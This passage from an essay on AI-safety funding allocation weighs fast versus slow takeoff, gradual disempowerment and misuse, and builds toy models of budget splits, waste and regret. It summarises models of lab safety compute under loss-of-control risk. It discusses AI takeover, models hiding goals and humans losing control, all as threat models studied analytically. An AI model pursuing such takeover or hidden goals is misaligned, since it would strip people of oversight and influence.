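But the organisations most in need of protection often can't afford it. Kapoor and Narayanan describe schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as under-defended, and consider the AI companies' programmes for defenders important but insufficient. They blame the American government for the lack of investment in resilience, and it has been slow to help. When they wrote, members of Congress had sent a letter urging better coordination on cyber risks, but its proposals were still only recommendations.

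Governments may also respond to the wrong danger. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, emphasises that people act on their interpretation of a situation, which may differ from the facts. He gives the example of customers who ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they believe it is about to fail. A slow takeoff with many small incidents could likewise lead governments to spend heavily on whichever threat got the most attention and neglect less visible ones. This is another reason for philanthropists to pay for work with few natural funders, such as training officials or studying how AI changes the balance of power.

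### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for AI as a normal technology is a reason to give slow worlds more weight. If AI spreads gradually, as they argued in 2025 for the Knight First Amendment Institute, inequality, mass surveillance, job losses and damage to democracy become far more important than catastrophic misalignment. These harms come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests, so controlling a few laboratories wouldn't prevent them. Most of the measures they recommend would help at any speed of takeoff, including support for a free press, technical expertise in government, early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. Computer security provides a precedent for this approach. When viruses and worms first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Society adapted through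 safer browsers, automated testing and faster repairs, without restricting access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that restricting access to powerful AI would work for long, since freely available models are only months behind the best.

Derek Thompson, whom Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their 2026 essay, replies that AI is different because dangerous abilities can emerge that even its developers don't expect. If he is right, past technologies are a poor guide, and governments might have to keep some products off the market. His reply weakens the argument from past technologies more than the case for the policies, since early-warning systems are even more useful against surprises. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a mere tool but allows that their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that defences must not slow down while adversaries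 improve their attacks.

One group of their proposals does depend on who is right about AI. They favour competition and openly released models, which would spread defensive tools widely and keep power from concentrating. They acknowledge that these measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control. A funder who is unsure how fast takeoff will happen can pay for the hospital's new scanner without promoting the release of powerful models.

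### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how humanity could lose control without a sudden takeover. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them. A state that needs its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them content, and it loses much of that reason if AI does the work. AI could also replace people in making decisions and producing culture, which would leave them less able to organise against further losses. Alignment wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because every AI system could obey its owner while people as a whole lost influence. A planner who accepts this argument should give more weight to slow takeoff, which would leave time for this process. Neglecting this risk would also be unusually hard to correct later, because people would be losing the power they needed to do so.

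The main reply is that people could deal with the problems as they appeared. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues this and guesses that catastrophes of this kind are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. It adds that handing decisions to AI need not be a loss, because people can be selfish and closed-minded, and aligned AI might pursue their interests better than they do.

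The reply is strongest if ordinary people have good AI advisers to warn them that they are losing influence. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* accepts that a personal, aligned AI for everyone would help, but points out that states and corporations pursue goals too. They could also use AI, and most could buy far more of it than a household. A warning is also of limited use to citizens who no longer have strikes or taxes to bargain with.

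A different objection, from Jedlička, is that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. In his reading, Kulveit and co-authors include feedback that worsens the danger but none that limits it, so society reaches catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He finds this implausible because people have often shaped or resisted new technologies. His criticism is fair against a forecast that treats the decline as inevitable, but a reasonable chance that resistance would fail or come too late is enough to justify funding work on the risk.

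Jedlička suggests that the expectation of advanced AI might set off major social conflict before the technology arrives. Workers who believe they are about to lose their livelihoods could turn against companies or the government years before job losses show up in the unemployment figures. If he is right, the slow arrival of job losses is a weaker reason to postpone labour-market policy.

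## Combining the estimates into an allocation

To turn these arguments into a budget, a funder has to combine estimates of how likely a fast takeoff is, how much each risk would matter in a fast or slow one, how quickly returns diminish, and how far work on one risk helps with the others. A small model can combine them and show which disagreements would change the budget a lot and which would hardly matter. It can't determine the right budget, because all its inputs are illustrative.

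### Three areas, two kinds of takeoff

Suppose the field divides its money among automated research, misuse and structural risks. Each area has a weight, invented for this example, that combines its importance and tractability.

| Area | Weight if takeoff is fast | Weight if takeoff is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research | 70 | 20 |
| Misuse | 15 | 40 |
| Structural risks | 15 | 40 |

If returns are logarithmic, each area's best share of the money equals its share of the weight. Nobody knows which kind of takeoff will happen, so the funder averages the two columns by their probabilities. At a 30% chance of a fast takeoff:

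best share for automated research = (0.3 × 70%) + (0.7 × 20%) = 35%

Misuse and structural risks get 32.5% each.

The best share for automated research rises if the same effort does more good in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. Suppose it does three times as much good, the factor that tlevin used for early arrival. A 30% chance of a fast takeoff then gets a weight of 90, against 70 for a slow one, or 56% of the total, and the best share becomes 48%. With a 50% chance of a fast takeoff, it becomes 57.5%.

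The weights keep automated research's share between 20% and 70%, whatever the probability of a fast takeoff. Someone who thinks a takeover would be far worse than any other harm might choose weights of 90/5/5 for a fast takeoff and 40/30/30 for a slow one. With those weights, a 30% chance of a fast takeoff would give automated research 55% of the budget, without any extra leverage. Two people who disagree about the budget can use the model to find out whether they disagree about the speed of takeoff or about how bad a takeover would be.

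These shares are targets for the whole field, so a single funder should try to fill the gaps. Suppose other funders have already spent $900 million, with 70% going to automated research and 15% each to misuse and structural risks, and a new funder arrives with $100 million. If the target for automated research is 35%, it should have $350 million of the combined billion, but it already has $630 million. The new funder should therefore give all her money to misuse and structural risks. She should give to automated research only if she thinks its best share is above 63%.

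### What a wrong split costs

The cost of a mistake is the good done by the best split minus the good done by the actual one. If w is an area's best share and x its actual share, then with logarithmic returns:

loss = sum over the areas of w × ln(w ÷ x)

waste = 1 − e^(−loss)

The waste is the fraction of the budget that the funder could have done without and still achieved as much good, by splitting the rest optimally.

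In a hypothetical split, 70% of a field's spending goes to automated research and 15% to each of the other two areas. If the best share for automated research is 35%, the loss is 0.35 × ln(0.35 ÷ 0.70) + 2 × 0.325 × ln(0.325 ÷ 0.15) = 0.26. The split wastes 23% of the money, so $100 million split this way does as much good as $77 million split in the best way.

| Chance of a fast takeoff | How much effort counts there | Best share for automated research | Waste from a 70/15/15 split |
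|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Same as in a slow one | 35% | 23% |
| 30% | Three times as much | 48% | 10% |
| 50% | Three times as much | 57.5% | 3% |

Moderate concentration does little harm because, at the best split, the next dollar does equal good in every area. Moving a little money away from that split therefore loses almost nothing. The loss on each further dollar grows as the split gets more lopsided. The next table shows this when the best share is 35%.

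| Share for automated research, with the rest divided equally | Waste | How many times more good the next dollar does in misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 1.9 |
| 70% | 23% | 4.3 |
| 90% | 59% | 17 |
| 98% | 85% | 91 |

At 70%, the next dollar would do more than four times as much good against misuse, yet the field would still achieve 77% of the good its money could have done.

Severely underfunding even one area also creates a lot of waste. If the field gave structural risks 1% of its funding and divided the rest equally between automated research and misuse, the waste would be 58%, more than twice that of the 70/15/15 split. Under the logarithmic rule, the first few million dollars spent in an unfunded area do a great deal of good, which the field would forgo.

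But the rule exaggerates the value of those first dollars. If returns instead grow with the square root of spending, as they may in a young field, spending everything on automated research wastes 63% in the first case rather than 100%, and the 70/15/15 split wastes 11% rather than 23%. Square-root returns also favour concentration. With a 30% chance of a fast takeoff, and effort counting three times as much if one happens, the best share for automated research rises from 48% to 63%, and a 70/15/15 split wastes only about 0.5%. Threefold leverage and slowly diminishing returns are therefore enough to justify heavy concentration even if a fast takeoff is unlikely, but the evidence for both assumptions is weak.

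### When a dollar works in more than one area

So far the model has assumed that money spent on one risk does nothing for the others. Spillover from work such as laboratory security changes this. Suppose that each dollar spent on automated research also does the work of s dollars in misuse and s dollars in structural risks. A dollar of effort on automated research then costs the field only 1 − 2s, because it saves 2s elsewhere. In the first case:

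best share for automated research = 35% ÷ (1 − 2s)

| Work done in each other area by a dollar on automated research | Best share for automated research | Direct spending on each other area | Waste from a 70/15/15 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 32.5% | 23% |
| 10 cents' worth | 44% | 28% | 9% |
| 20 cents' worth | 58% | 21% | 1% |
| 30 cents' worth | 87.5% | 6% | 1% |

As spillover rises, misuse and structural risks get less direct funding, but direct spending and spillover together give each the equivalent of 32.5% of the budget in every row. At 30 cents of spillover, most of that comes from work on automated research, and a 70% share for that work would be too low.

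Spillover affects the best share more than any other input over the ranges considered here. Raising the chance of a fast takeoff from 20% to 60% moves the best share from 30% to 50%, and tripling leverage at a 30% chance moves it from 35% to 48%. Going from no spillover to 30 cents raises it by more than 50 percentage points. The effect gets stronger as spillover rises, with the third ten cents raising the share far more than the first.

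Nobody appears to have measured spillover. A funder could get a rough figure by asking misuse specialists how much of their own budget they would give up to save a particular alignment grant. If they would give up $1 million to save a $10 million grant, its spillover into misuse is about 10 cents on the dollar. The answers would probably vary widely with the type of work. To someone who works on cyberattacks, securing a laboratory's computers might be worth 40 cents on the dollar, and a method for detecting whether a model hides its goals might be worth two cents. If so, the funder should favour work with high spillover rather than increase the budget for automated research across the board.

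Harmful side effects are subtracted from spillover. If alignment work did 10 cents' worth of good against misuse but also 10 cents' worth of harm by making it easier for a small group to seize power, the two would cancel and the best share would return to 35%.

The case for concentration also weakens if spillover runs in the other direction too. Work on misuse could help prevent takeover, for instance by making hospitals and power grids harder for humans or AIs to break into. Suppose each dollar spent on automated research does 20 cents' worth of work in each of the other areas, and each dollar spent on those areas does 20 cents' worth on automated research. The best share for automated research then falls from 58% to 42%. If misuse and structural work also help each other at the same rate, it falls to 36%, almost back to its value before counting spillover. Anyone who defends concentration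 by appealing to spillover therefore has to show that work on automated research helps the other areas more than work on those areas helps it.

### Expected value or least regret

Informed people can reasonably disagree widely about the probability behind all these shares. A funder who doesn't want to choose a probability can instead pick the split whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what a split achieves and what the best split in hindsight would have achieved. This table uses the earlier model, without spillover or extra leverage.

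| Share for automated research | Reason to choose it | Waste if takeoff is fast | Waste if takeoff is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Certainty that takeoff will be slow | 44% | 0% |
| 35% | Highest expected value at a 30% chance of a fast takeoff | 22% | 5% |
| 44.5% | Smallest worst-case regret | 12% | 12% |
| 70% | Certainty that takeoff will be fast | 0% | 41% |

To minimise regret, the funder would put 44.5% into automated research, compared with 35% to maximise expected value. The larger share protects her against the worst outcome of the 35% split, a fast takeoff for which she has underprepared, but she does worse if takeoff is slow.

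The regret-minimising rule doesn't require a funder to state a probability, but it gives the same split as maximising expected value with a 49% chance of a fast takeoff. Someone who puts the chance at 4% should find that hard to accept, because on her own figures this split wastes about 10% of the budget. The result also depends on which scenarios the funder includes. A scenario in which structural risks had nearly all the weight would shift money towards them, even if hardly anyone believed in it. The rule is most useful to a funder who has no evidence about which of two serious possibilities is likelier.

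People often argue that planners should prepare for AI to arrive early because underpreparing does more harm than overpreparing. Sarma and colleagues set out both sides of this argument. If AI arrives early and governments are unprepared, the damage will be obvious and people will know whom to blame. If it arrives late, the early investment in expertise and testing is still useful. But the harm from too much precaution is easy to overlook because it is spread out and delayed, and nobody can count the research that never happened. Taken to extremes, the argument can justify almost any amount of spending on safety.

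In the three-area model, preparing only for a slow takeoff wastes 44% if the takeoff is fast, and preparing only for a fast one wastes 41% if it is slow. These losses are similar, so any large asymmetry has to come from the stakes, for instance because effort does more good in a fast takeoff. If it does three times as much good there, the share for automated research that minimises regret rises to about 52%, only a few points above the 48% that maximises expected value at a 30% chance of a fast takeoff.

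Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with investments that are valuable in every scenario, such as technical expertise in government and the capacity to test AI systems. They would treat policies that make sense only on a particular timeline separately, and reassess them as evidence arrives. In the model, this amounts to looking for work with high spillover before debating the split. That seems right for the early part of a budget, but the field still has to divide what is left after funding the work that everyone agrees on.

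### Gan's models of safety budgets

The weight given to automated research depends partly on how much safety research would reduce the risk of takeover if a fast takeoff happened. The economist Li Gan modelled this in three papers from October and November 2026. The papers are about how AI laboratories use their chips, not how philanthropists divide grants, but they show how the value of safety work might depend on how long takeoff lasts.

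In Gan's model of compute, one laboratory begins with 50% of its chips on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% serving customers. The 18-month takeoff and the 75% chance that humans lose control both come from the AI Futures Project's example. In the model, half of what the laboratory learns about safety needs no dedicated chips, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of chips on safety. Doubling that share to 10% therefore speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth.

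If customers give up services worth about two months of what they would normally get during takeoff, the laboratory can keep 14.8% of its chips on safety throughout, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. With the same loss to customers, the chance falls to 51% if the laboratory starts with more than a third of its chips on safety and tapers to 5% by the halfway point in capability. This plan does better because early knowledge protects against every later danger, and customers lose less while the models are still weak. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the front-loaded plan lowers it to 14%.

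Gan also tries a takeoff of 36 months, which is longer than a fast takeoff but short for a slow one. The starting risk stays at 75%, and customers give up the same fraction of their services, but for twice as long. The front-loaded plan reduces the risk to 25%, compared with 51% in the 18-month case, mainly because safety knowledge has twice as long to build up.

This result counts against assuming that safety work always has more leverage in a faster takeoff. At the same starting risk, the plan removes about 50 percentage points of risk over 36 months and 24 points over 18 months. A fast takeoff could still have higher leverage if its starting risk were much greater, or if far fewer people had prepared for it. A funder needs one of those reasons to triple the value of effort in a fast takeoff, because a shorter takeoff alone doesn't justify it.

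A 36-month takeoff is well within the range that forecasters take seriously. Gan cites AI Futures Project forecasts for this period with medians from 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years. Even the fastest forecast therefore gives a 10% chance that takeoff lasts more than 3.6 years.

The productivity of safety research is the biggest unknown. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator could promise both a cap on monthly risk and no more than a year of delay. Without any safety knowledge, the final model in the scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so research has to halve the danger nearly six times. That would take at least 17 months even if every chip went to safety, and the regulator has 30 months. If research were half as productive as the scenario assumes, it would take at least 34 months, and no plan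 could keep both promises. More chips would offer limited help, because putting 20 times as many on safety makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

Uncertainty about productivity matters less for choosing a budget than for knowing whether it will be enough. In the model of compute, Gan has a regulator minimise regret across 13 versions of how safety research might work. In the ten where safety research doesn't also speed up capability, the chosen split comes within 0.15 percentage points of the best split possible with full knowledge. In the other three, it can be up to 5.9 points worse. Yet if research is only a quarter as productive as assumed, the same split leaves a 97% chance of catastrophe.

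Competition makes safety spending less effective relative to speed limits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing for a commercial prize. Requiring each to put 25% of its chips into safety research lowers the risk from 75% to 54%. Limiting capability research at all three, which stretches takeoff from 18 to 69 months, lowers the risk to 4%. If these figures were right, a speed limit with a 30% chance of adoption would do about as much good in expectation as a safety requirement that was certain to pass. This gives a funder some reason to spend part of the automated-research budget on policy, although the 4% figure assumes that safety knowledge keeps accumulating throughout the longer takeoff.

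Laboratories also have to decide where the extra chips should come from. Gan finds that if more than about 64% of a laboratory's chips go to capability research, the laboratory loses less by slowing that research than by taking chips from customers. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. However, that figure includes free users and internal use, so the share spent on capability research could be below the threshold.

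All three models assume that takeoff occurs. They begin when AI can automate coding, and the 75% applies to a takeoff at full speed. A funder therefore has to multiply the benefits they estimate by the chance of such a takeoff. At a 30% chance, the 24-point reduction shrinks to about 7 points, and at 4% to about one. The models also count only loss of control as a catastrophe. They can help a funder estimate how much weight to give takeover, but they don't estimate what the same money would do against engineered pathogens or a seizure of power.

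### Bad decisions and bad luck

The three-area model can also help judge the choices made in 2025. The table applies it to the range of probabilities for a fast takeoff beginning before 2031. That range was 2% to 36% on the evidence of 2025 and 4% to 36% on the evidence of late 2026.

| | On the evidence of 2025 | On the evidence of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best share for automated research, if effort counts equally | 21–38% | 22–38% |
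| Best share, if effort counts three times as much in a fast takeoff | 23–51% | 26–51% |
| Waste from a 70/15/15 split across both rows | 7–40% | 7–39% |

These ranges treat every other future as a slow takeoff, so they are somewhat too low for anyone who thinks a fast takeoff could begin after 2031.

The new evidence hardly changes the results. Suppose a funder put the chance at 10% in 2025 and gave automated research 25% of her budget. She now puts the chance at 20%, which raises her best share to 30%. She should adjust her next grants, but by her new estimate the old split wasted less than 1% of the budget.

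The laboratories' progress in 2026 doesn't justify a funder's choice of 70/15/15 in 2025. Without spillover, that split was too concentrated at every probability in the range, and it still is. But if each dollar spent on automated research did 20 cents' worth of work in each other area, and spending in those areas did little for automated research, the split wasted less than 10% across the whole range in both years. Whether it was a bad decision therefore depends on what the funder could reasonably have believed about spillover, and the events of 2026 provided little evidence about that.

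Knowing how takeoff turned out wouldn't settle the question either. Suppose two funders agreed in 2025 on a 30% chance of a fast takeoff, equal leverage and no spillover. The first gave automated research 35% and the second gave it 70%. If takeoff turns out to be fast, the first will have wasted 22% and the second nothing, but the first still made the better decision and the second was lucky. If takeoff is slow, the first will have wasted 5% and the second 41%. The 5% is bad luck, because the best decision available in 2025 would have wasted as much. Most of the 41% comes from a bad decision, because the second funder could have avoided it using only what they believed in 2025.
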